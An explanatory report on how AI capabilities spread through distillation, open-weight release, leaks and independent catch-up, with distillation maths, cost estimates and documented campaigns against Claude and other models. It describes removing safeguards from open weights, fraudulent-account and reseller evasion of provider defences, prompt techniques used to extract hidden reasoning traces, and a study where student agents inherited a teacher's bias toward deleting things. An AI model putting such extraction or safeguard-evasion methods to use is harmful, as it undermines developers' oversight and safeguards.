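# How AI capabilities spread through distillation, open-weight release and leaks, and why formal governance misses these routes

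## What does it mean for an AI capability to spread, and by which routes does it happen?

An AI capability spreads when other people's systems become able to do something that one developer's system can already do. Researchers also call this diffusion or proliferation. The capability might be translating between languages, writing working software, or finding software flaws that an attacker could exploit. The first developer may help the capability spread, try to prevent it and fail, or play no part because a rival has done similar research. These cases differ in who made the decision, who knows about it and what anyone can do afterwards, so a rule that works for one may have no effect on another.

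### How developers make a model, and how other people reach it

The models discussed here are neural networks, programs made of layers of simple processing units joined by a vast number of connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that expresses its strength. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time in response to the network's mistakes.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text, images and other material through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. This produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not yet been fitted to a purpose. In post-training, the developer gives the model examples of the work it should do (supervised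 fine-tuning), or rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones (reinforcement learning). Post-training needs less computing power than pre-training, but a growing share of recent progress has come from it and from letting models work for longer on each question. Such models write out intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and many providers hide or summarise it.

Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Most of what that money buys ends up in the model's weights, which are stored as a file. For a model the size of Meta's Llama 4, the file can be several hundred gigabytes, according to the newsletter article *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. A file that size is slow to download, but anyone who has it and enough hardware can run the model or train it further to change how it behaves.

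A developer therefore has to decide who gets the weights. The weights of a closed model stay on servers that the developer controls, and everyone else uses the model through a chat application or an API, the interface through which customers' own software sends requests and receives answers. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API without giving them the weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A few developers publish their training data and code as well, but most do not, so "open source", the usual name in the press, fits most of these models badly. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have restrictive licences and come without their training code. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public, because from then on people can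 copy, modify and rehost the model where the developer cannot see it.

Developers use safeguards to stop a model from giving dangerous help. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, including filters on its inputs and outputs, and staff or software that monitor accounts for signs of abuse. A person who downloads the weights gets only the trained refusals, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns that users can remove safeguards from open-weight models quickly and cheaply. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* gives the example of Z.ai, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, which can protect its own hosted service but cannot control a copy on someone else's machine.

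### A copy of the model, or another system that does the same work

The spread of a capability is different from the spread of a model, though the two are easy to confuse. A model spreads when a second party has the same weights. The copy has all the original's strengths, errors and trained refusals, and anyone with both files could confirm the match by comparing them number by number. A capability spreads when a second party has a different model, perhaps of another size and design, that can do the same work. The weights need not match anywhere, so testing both systems is the only way to establish the similarity, which is a matter of degree. The second model might equal the first at mathematics but lag well behind it at reading diagrams. A claim that a capability has spread therefore needs to specify the capability, the level and the test.

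Developers have long been able to share a capability without sharing the model itself. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, observes that a trained model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy, and a tool that people can use. A cloud service can let customers use the tool without giving them the information they would need to rebuild it. He argues that publishing a model with some of the information withheld is a poor substitute, because no partial disclosure limits people to harmless uses. For example, researchers at Microsoft published the chatbot DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could not generate any text unless they found replacement code online, which gave them the complete chatbot.

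Distillation complicates this division. Every answer the tool gives is information, and with enough answers a customer can train a different model to do some of the same work. Shevlane's definition of structured access allows for the general problem by including controls on reproduction as well as on use. A provider that blocks harmful requests but ignores copying therefore meets only half of the definition.

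### The routes

The table sets out four routes. The last of them, independent development, involves no copying and serves as the baseline for judging the others.

| Route | What crosses over | Who decides | Does the first developer notice? | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Outputs of the model, from which another model learns part of the capability | The developer of the new model, with or without the first developer's consent | Sometimes: it can see the requests but has to infer their purpose | No, though the first developer can cut off further outputs |
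| Open-weight release | The weights themselves, including any trained refusals | The first developer | It knows of the release but cannot see most later use | No: download sites can delete the file, but existing copies remain |
| Leakage | Weights, code, methods, or somebody's restricted access | A thief, an insider or a careless partner | Perhaps late, perhaps never | Not for files or know-how; the developer can cancel a stolen login |
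| Independent development | Nothing directly, though both developers may draw on the same published research | The second developer | Usually only when the second developer announces or releases its model | There is no copy to withdraw |

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The next section explains how this transfers a capability. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. Distillation is unauthorised when somebody distils another developer's model against that developer's terms, which does not by itself make it illegal. Closed-model companies tend to use stronger words. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, refers to "malicious actors", but it also concedes that every method it lists has benign uses and that this makes detection hard. A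 request for a worked solution to a physics problem looks much the same whether it comes from someone studying physics or from a competitor training a student model. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it cannot directly raise the best performance, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects it to speed up the spread of advanced capabilities, even from closed models.

Open-weight release is the only route that the original developer chooses. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people get the weights, can remove a model, which deters casual users but does not stop anyone who kept a copy or knows someone who did.

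Leakage covers anything that gets out without the developer deciding to release it, and its effects depend on what got out. Stolen weights give the thief an exact copy of the model, while a stolen training method at most lets the recipient reproduce the model's capability, once they have the chips and data to train their own. Stolen weights could also be more dangerous than published ones. A developer that plans to publish its weights can filter dangerous material out of the training data, whereas one that expects to keep them private may rely on filters and monitoring that don't apply to a stolen copy.

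AI capabilities can spread through independent development, with followers catching up even when nobody copies anything. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) explains this with a simple model. As methods and chips improve, a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). The same improvements also let each developer get better performance from its existing budget (the performance effect). Suppose a very large investor is the first to reach some capability. After further improvements, a developer with a moderate budget can train a model with the same capability, but by then the large investor has moved on to something better.

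The effect of copying a capability depends on how soon the follower would have developed it anyway, so evidence of copying alone does not show that it made much difference. The usual test for open-weight releases makes a similar comparison. It considers "marginal risk", which is the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cautions that many small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

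In practice, these routes combine. A company can distil a closed model, improve the resulting model through its own research, and then publish the weights for anyone to build on. Someone who builds on those weights has had no dealings with the original model's developer and may not know that it was involved.

### Dangers and benefits

Spread matters for catastrophic risk because a dangerous capability can travel without its safeguards. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. If such a model does have the capability, its safeguards keep it from the wrong user, but someone with the weights can train the refusals away. Distillation may also strip out safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a student model can pick up the teacher's skills with little of its safety training,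 and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls illicitly distilled models unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Neither document reports a test of this, and both come from the closed-model side of the dispute. Whoever develops the student model can add new safeguards, but the decision is theirs. Safeguards on closed models can fail too. The Next Web reports that the non-profit FAR.AI found many prompts that defeat the safeguards of models from xAI and Google, though the developers can patch those models. According to Tse and colleagues, running and altering the largest open-weight models takes a lot of hardware and expertise, so the risk comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Borders don't stop open-weight models from spreading, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats their misuse as a problem that all countries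 share.

This spread also does a great deal of good. Researchers who want to study how a model works inside often need its weights, which an API does not give them. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patients' records there, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can adapt a model to it. Distillation produces models small enough to run on a phone. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, thinks that the world would be more dangerous if American developers stopped releasing open-weight models, because others would keep supplying less safe ones. How far such benefits justify a release depends on the model. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that the benefits may outweigh the added risk. But the report makes that judgement only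 about models "not capable enough to be dangerous", which excludes the more capable models whose release is harder to judge.

### What access terms take for granted

Access terms are the conditions that a developer sets, or that a government negotiates with it, on who may use a model and for what. They range from the terms of service that every customer accepts to restricted-access programmes, which give a model or a feature only to vetted users. An early example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI, later the maker of ChatGPT, offered from 2020 through an API. OpenAI approved the users, and outside companies needed its approval for the applications they built. Arrangements of this sort rest on three assumptions:

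1. There is an identifiable counterparty, a person or organisation that has accepted the terms and that the provider can name.
2. The provider can see the use, well enough to tell whether it breaks the terms.
3. The provider can withdraw access, and withdrawing it ends the use.

In Shevlane's account of cloud services, users log in, and the developer monitors what they do and can block offenders or withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Tse and colleagues list nearly the same powers. They note that many existing safety protocols assume a developer can control access, monitor use or roll back a release, and that publishing the weights removes all of these powers.

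Someone who downloads a model's weights may have accepted a licence, but the developer generally cannot identify them, monitor how they use the model or take it back. Someone who steals the weights has not agreed to any terms, and a developer who builds the capability independently has no obligations to the original developer and no access that the original developer could revoke.

The assumptions only appear to hold for distillation. The provider can log every request and close an account, but the name on the account may not be the real user's. Anthropic describes proxy resellers that sell access to its models through networks of fraudulent accounts, which hide the real user. The log records the questions and answers but not the training, which happens on computers the provider can't observe. Closing the account prevents further answers, but the customer keeps those already saved.

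## How does distillation carry a capability from one model to another?

The answers that a customer saves from a closed model (the teacher) transfer capability only when somebody trains another model (the student) on them. How much of the teacher's ability the student gains depends on how much of the teacher's working the customer could see and on what the student could already do.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

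A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

In ordinary language model training, the target at each step is the single token that came next in the training text. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) proposed training a student model to reproduce all the probabilities a trained model gives, including those for wrong answers, which carry information about how the trained model generalises. For example, an image classifier has a tiny chance of mistaking a BMW for a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of mistaking it for a carrot. By reproducing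 these probabilities, the student learns which things resemble each other as well as which label is right.

A confident teacher gives wrong answers such small probabilities that they hardly affect the training. Hinton and colleagues therefore divide every logit by a number T, the temperature, before they apply the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the teacher's logit for token i and pᵢ is the resulting probability. T is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The same formula at the same temperature gives the student's probabilities, qᵢ. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the distillation loss:

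L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The T² compensates for the higher temperature, which weakens the training signal by roughly that factor. Where the right answers are known, Hinton and colleagues add a second term, with a lower weight, that rewards the student for predicting them. After training, the student runs at a temperature of 1.

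Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens. The teacher's logits are 6, 3 and 0, the student's are 3, 0 and 0, and T is 3.

| | Canberra | Sydney | banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability at T = 1 | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 |
| Teacher's probability at T = 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Student's probability at T = 3 | 0.576 | 0.212 | 0.212 |
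| Push on the student's logit from distillation | +0.27 | +0.10 | −0.37 |
| Push from ordinary training on "Canberra" | +0.09 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The loss is 7.98, and the lowest value it could reach with this teacher is 7.49. The last two rows show the direction and strength of the change from each kind of training. Ordinary training lowers "Sydney" and "banana" equally, because its target gives all wrong tokens the same value. Distillation raises "Sydney" and lowers "banana", so the student learns that "Sydney" is the more sensible mistake.

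Hinton and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146, but the smaller one made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's overall bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It could have learned about 3s only from the small probability of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. So when a student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities, leaving a subject out of the training examples does not guarantee that the student learns nothing about it.

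### When only text is visible

Customers of models such as GPT-5 or Claude get text and no logits. Training a student on that text is called black-box distillation, and *SODA* (2026), a paper on methods for it, sets out the standard procedure. The customer collects prompts, records the teacher's response to each, and fine-tunes the student to make those responses more probable. For a prompt x and a response y, the loss is

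L = −log q(y | x)

averaged over all the pairs, where q(y | x) is the probability that the student would write exactly that response. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a model in place of human writers.

The customer cannot see the teacher's probabilities, only text sampled from them. Someone who asked the teacher for Australia's capital a hundred times would get "Canberra" about 95 times and "Sydney" about five. "Banana" would appear about once in 425 answers. With enough answers, the text-only loss approaches the original loss at a temperature of 1, but conveying the same detail takes many more examples.

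How much a student model learns depends heavily on what the teacher's responses contain. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports an experiment in which Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, was trained on responses from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, the student scored 0.76% before training, 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on the teachers' reasoning traces. Training on summaries of the traces helped less than training on the full versions, though generally more than training on answers alone. On MATH, a harder set, the student scored 12% to 16% with traces and 11% with questions and answers. The starting score on GSM8K is so low that the untrained model may have been failing to present its answers in the expected form, in which case part of the improvement came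 from learning the format.

Agents carry out tasks by using software tools, and another model can learn from their visible actions even when their reasoning is hidden. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) uses simulated customer service tasks, in which the model has to call tools to book a flight or help a shopper. Weaker models rarely complete such tasks by themselves, but a record of a frontier model's actions shows them how.

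The teacher model can also write the training examples. Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how Alibaba researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o write examples in languages other than Chinese. They improved and graded these examples, then trained smaller models on them. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reused about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and ended up with 10,750 bilingual examples.

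Lastly, the teacher can act as a grader in reinforcement learning. The student makes several attempts at a problem, the teacher judges them, and training makes the better attempts more likely. For some subjects, a model can write the tests once, and the student can then practise against them without further help from a teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek had one of its earlier models write programs to generate test cases for more than 7,600 competition programming problems. DeepSeek threw out cases that correct solutions failed and chose those that exposed wrong solutions.

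### Letting the student make its own mistakes

A student that trains only on the teacher's solutions learns to continue a solution that has gone well so far. In use, it has to continue its own work, and an early mistake can lead to a situation that its training examples didn't cover. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an attempt and the teacher then guides it on that attempt. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes the purpose as closing the gap between fixed demonstrations and what a model meets in deployment. A trainer with the teacher's logits can use them to score every token of the attempt, while one with only the teacher's text can still have the teacher grade or correct it.

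*Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a large gain from a teacher that returned only text. The teacher was a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and the student was Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights. The method graded the student's attempts against a rubric, and the student's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 24% to 65%. An adversarial method with the same teacher added only 3 points, so the gain depends heavily on how the training uses the teacher's text.

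The improvement was also narrow. On three tests outside competition mathematics, covering graduate-level science, medical conversations and following instructions, no gain reached two points. The student started in a mode without extended reasoning, but the Qwen3 models also have a mode with it, so some of the improvement may have come from reviving a skill that Alibaba had already trained into the model.

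On-policy distillation can also fail outright. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found that teachers with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights from the same model family were indistinguishable from the student's side. A larger model from the same family may therefore have little new to teach. They fixed failing runs by first fine-tuning the student on the teacher's own solutions, or by choosing prompts that suited the teacher. They leave open whether the method will work for very long tasks.

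Some developers use self-distillation, which works without a separate teacher model. They give a model extra information, such as the correct solution, and train the same model to do as well without it. This requires the model to be fairly competent already. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) reports that a student with 4 billion weights typically isn't competent enough on realistic web tasks. Its method therefore uses a frontier model as the teacher, but fits the teacher's guidance to the student's own situation and style.

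### From copied style to copied skill

In 2023, text-only distillation seemed to transfer style more than capability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) examined open models that developers had fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. It concluded that these models had picked up ChatGPT's style and persona and had become better at following instructions, but remained well behind ChatGPT in factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing the gap. The findings implied that companies with powerful base models would keep their lead, because competitors could not make up for a weak base model through imitation.

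DeepSeek's January 2025 results overturned this for coding and problem solving. DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model, largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. It then used R1 to generate 800,000 examples and fine-tuned six smaller open-weight models on them, going through the set two or three times. It did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models. The table shows the percentage of problems each model solved in a single attempt, as measured by DeepSeek. Model sizes are in billions of weights (B).

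| Model | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Llama 70B, distilled | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Qwen 32B, distilled | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen 7B, distilled | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
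| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

DeepSeek trained one Qwen 32B model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no teacher, and trained another to imitate R1. The first solved 47% of the AIME problems and the second solved 73%. At this size, copying a stronger model's reasoning worked better than learning to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and it needed far less computing power.

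Still, reinforcement learning did work without a teacher. DeepSeek knew that a recent base model might have absorbed other models' reasoning from the web, and it reports that its own base model's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. So it repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released in August 2024, before the first reasoning model. Reinforcement learning brought that model to 22% on AIME 2024, against 8% for the ordinary version. Distillation is therefore a shortcut to this kind of skill, but a follower with enough computing power can gain it without distillation.

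The students started from better base models than the imitations of 2023 had, and they learned from long worked reasoning instead of finished chat replies. DeepSeek's experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, but the GSM8K result suggests that the reasoning accounts for a good deal of the improvement, since the same student gained little from answers and a lot from reasoning traces.

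A student may need surprisingly few of these traces. For *s1* (2025), researchers collected 59,000 questions and kept 1,000. Fine-tuning on those 1,000, with reasoning from a Google model, was enough for strong results, according to *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025). The same paper disputes the claim that s1 learned from its teacher to perform better the longer it reasoned. Other models showed this pattern without distillation, mainly because cutting their reasoning short made them worse.

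A thousand examples are far too few to teach a model mathematics from scratch. More likely, the student model had already learned the mathematics in pre-training, and the examples taught it to work through problems at length.

### Why a stronger teacher can produce a weaker student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), researchers at Apple and Oxford, ran what was to their knowledge the largest controlled study of distillation. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, they trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. The students had access to the teachers' full probabilities. The researchers measured success by cross-entropy, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better.

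A teacher's size and the amount of its training data affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy. Better teachers produced better students up to a point, after which the students got worse, an effect researchers call the capacity gap. As the teacher improves, its probabilities become harder for the student to reproduce, until the student can no longer benefit.

Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation beats ordinary training only while the student's data or computing budget stays below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. The teacher must also already exist or have further uses, because training one just to make a single student takes more computing than it saves. A company that distils a competitor's model meets this second condition, since the competitor has already paid to train the teacher.

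These experiments used logits to help train models to predict web text, so the exact thresholds don't apply to somebody buying answers through an API. But a similar mismatch appears with reasoning traces. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reviews evidence that small models struggle to learn from the traces of much stronger ones, even when every step is correct. It proposes testing whether a correct solution suits a student by giving the student the first part and checking how often it can finish the rest. If it seldom can, the solution is poor training material for that student.

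A trace that states only the conclusion leaves out the reasoning, while a detailed derivation may be in a form that is hard for the student model to learn. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) addresses this problem by starting from the student's own attempts and using evidence to repair them. Tailoring answers to one student takes extra work, and those answers may suit another student less well.

### What the answers cost

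A rough calculation shows where distillation saves money. Suppose a company wants 800,000 examples, the number DeepSeek used, and gets each from a single exchange. Suppose also that each question has 122 tokens, the average in DeepSeek's mathematics data, and each response has 8,793, R1's average on a set of 2024 competition problems. The calculation assumes a price of $25 per million tokens for both input and output, which is not any provider's actual price. The total cost is proportional to this price.

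A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. The calculation assumes that a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, the rate DeepSeek uses in its accounts.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 800,000 × 8,793 tokens at $25 per million | $176,000 |
| Questions | 800,000 × 122 tokens at $25 per million | $2,000 |
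| Fine-tuning a 32B student | Three passes over 7 billion tokens, 2,800 chip-hours | $6,000 |
| **Total for distillation** | | **$184,000** |
| Pre-training DeepSeek-V3, the base of R1 | 14.8 trillion tokens, 37 billion weights active at a time, 2.3 million chip-hours | $4.6 million |
| Turning that base into R1 | DeepSeek's figure | $294,000 |

Distillation costs about a twenty-sixth of the $4.9 million for training R1 from scratch. That comparison overstates the saving, because the student is a much smaller model and somebody had to pre-train it too. Pre-training the student is the largest cost in the table, but a company that downloads an open-weight base model avoids it.

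If the company already has a base as good as V3, the last row is the relevant comparison, and distillation saves only about $110,000. The more valuable saving may be in research, since DeepSeek's figure covers chip rental for the listed runs but not salaries. R1 was also far cheaper than today's leading systems.

The estimate could be too high, because DeepSeek's 800,000 examples included material other than reasoning problems, and those responses were probably shorter. It could also be too low, because a careful company discards wrong answers, and if it kept one in four, the responses would cost about $700,000. If the provider hides the reasoning, the customer would also receive much less useful text than the calculation assumes. The responses for a set of 1,000 traces like that of s1 would cost about $220.

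### What does not carry over

Broad knowledge transfers poorly through text. The student can learn a fact from the teacher only if the collected answers contain or imply it, and those answers are a small body of text. The 7 billion tokens in the cost example are about 1/2,100 of the 14.8 trillion used to pre-train V3. In DeepSeek's results, the student with 1.5 billion weights scored three times as high as GPT-4o on competition mathematics but much lower on graduate science, which depends more on what a model knows.

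Longer reasoning doesn't supply facts a model lacks. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested models on 1,000 short factual questions. For most of them, more reasoning brought no consistent gain in accuracy, and it sometimes led to more invented answers. So one finding from 2023 has held up, namely that imitations of ChatGPT failed to copy its factual accuracy.

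A student model can lack its teacher's safeguards for several reasons. Filters and account monitoring run outside the teacher model, so training on its answers doesn't copy them. DeepSeek's service, for example, checks conversations against a list of keywords and sends suspicious ones to a second model for review. In DeepSeek's tests, R1 gave unsafe responses to 25.2% of risky questions without this system and to 8.5% with it. A student could in principle learn the teacher's trained refusals, but only if the training set includes them, and someone collecting solutions to mathematics problems has no reason to ask questions the teacher would refuse. DeepSeek also didn't put its distilled models through the final stage of R1's training, which was partly meant to make R1 less harmful.

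Distillation can pass on a teacher model's bad habits, even though it may not pass on its safeguards. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), student models learned from teacher agents with a bias towards deleting things. Students with 8 billion weights then deleted things in 35.5% of cases on average, compared with 1.2% without the biased teacher. The rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs, but the effect also appeared in models with 14 and 32 billion weights. A habit of this kind can appear throughout a teacher's ordinary work, whereas a refusal appears only when somebody makes a forbidden request.

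The student's base model limits what distillation can achieve. Trained on the same 800,000 examples, DeepSeek's student models scored from 29% to 73% on AIME 2024, and the smallest scored lowest. In separate reinforcement learning experiments, DeepSeek found that its smaller base models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer and could not make use of extended reasoning.

Distillation also requires computing power. Fine-tuning on saved answers is cheap, as the cost example shows, but on-policy methods require the student to write many attempts. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning gives an idea of the scale. The model made 16 attempts at every question, each up to tens of thousands of tokens long, and the first run alone took about 198 hours on 512 chips. A developer distilling into its own large model must also pre-train that model first and then have enough chips to serve it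 to users.

The published experiments provide the least evidence about large students, which matter most to the dispute over catching up. DeepSeek's largest student had 70 billion weights and most of those in the 2026 papers had 8 billion or fewer, while the companies accused of unauthorised distillation build models many times larger. A student close to its teacher's level has less to gain from imitation, and DeepSeek expects that further advances may still need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

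## How much unauthorised distillation has been documented, and how much catching up does it explain?

Beyond these small experiments, nearly all the evidence about unauthorised distillation comes from American companies and agencies that accuse Chinese developers of it. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. During 2026 it attributed at least 206 million exchanges with its Claude models to Chinese companies, where an exchange is roughly one request and the model's response. There is much less public evidence about how much those exchanges improved the Chinese models.

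### The accusations by date

The dispute began when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. OpenAI began privately raising concerns about distillation soon afterwards, according to a Bloomberg report in Taipei Times (2026). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, spoke publicly about distillation the same month, according to Wildeford in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*.

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers in a memo to the House of Representatives' select committee on China on 12 February 2026. It said it had detected new, disguised methods of evading its defences. Reuters reported, in a story carried by The News, that OpenAI had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees. Most of the hostile activity came from China, with occasional traces from Russia, according to a summary by Caixin Global (2026).

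Anthropic published its first counts eleven days later, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges. In June it wrote to the Senate about operators affiliated with Alibaba, who had used nearly 25,000 more fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes campaigns by seven companies and gives counts for five. All the figures in the table are minimums.

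| Company | February disclosure | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 28.8 million (22 April to 5 June) | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | – | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | No count |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | – | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Z.ai | – | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
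| SenseTime | – | – | No count |

The February and September figures cover different periods, so they can be added, giving a total of 206 million exchanges. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, gives dates for the June figure that overlap with the September period by about five weeks, so up to 28.8 million exchanges could appear in both counts. Using Anthropic's minimum figures, the total across all its disclosures is between 206 and 235 million.

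The American government took up these accusations in 2026. In April White House science and technology director Michael Kratsios issued a memo about foreign distillation campaigns that singled out China. In early September the NSA, CISA and FBI jointly published the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and said they had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies also judged that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

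On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The campaign began on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, with 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users. OpenAI believes that people associated with Moonshot were at its core, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI is not sure all the operators were a single actor. OpenAI did not publish a success rate or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

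For its November review, carried by Khaleej Times, Reuters read more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The Chinese researchers and companies that wrote them had no interest in proving an American accusation. Besides the work at Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University on multilingual training examples, the documents include a February 2026 paper by researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan. The researchers had GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such teams. The documents also describe software that automates distillation and specialist workers who prepare the training material.

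Reuters found that distillation was a mainstream industrial practice, much of it in the open, but found no order from Beijing to copy American models. In its documents, the government encourages distillation in general as a way to get cheaper AI into factories.

### How the companies got access

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Chinese developer that wants to use it usually goes through a proxy reseller. Anthropic says these resellers open thousands of accounts under false identities, pay with fake or stolen cards, and use API keys stolen from legitimate customers. They spread requests across Anthropic's own API and the cloud platforms that offer Claude, and they replace accounts that Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic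 banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

The NSA, CISA and FBI describe other ways to access models, including third-party services that combine many models behind one interface and remove information about the user. They say companies also saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

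Many people use a proxy reseller just to use the model, and SCSP cautions that the presence of a reseller does not prove that every customer is distilling. But the reseller can keep everything that passes through it. Anthropic says that resellers often save conversations without their customers' knowledge and sell them. SenseTime, for example, trained on logs of Claude conversations that it had bought from data vendors. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own reseller, which offers Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers from this that MiniMax wanted the conversations for training.

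Bought logs are a harder problem for the provider than direct requests, as Martindale (2026) also says in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The buyer never contacts the provider, which sees only genuine questions from real people.

Some companies also used their own customers' requests to collect training data from Claude. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some customers' requests to Claude, passed off the answers as their own models' work, and trained on saved exchanges. In one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek selected customers who used its models through certain coding tools. Xiaomi let its own model answer, then replayed the saved sessions to Claude to produce training data. The customers had no way of knowing, and some of what they sent was sensitive,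 including footage from surveillance cameras in Chengdu and working login details for a Russian government database.

Forwarding also makes it harder to tell how good a Chinese model is. Anyone who tested Kimi, Moonshot's model, through the company's service in those ten days may have been testing Claude. Tests on downloaded weights do not have this problem.

The campaigns worked hard to get hidden reasoning traces, the most useful material for training a student model. Some companies instructed Claude to write its reasoning into the visible answer or to translate earlier reasoning into another language. One tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked. Others used the protected record of a model's reasoning that the provider sends back to the customer's software. They submitted the record in a new conversation and got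 the model to write it out.

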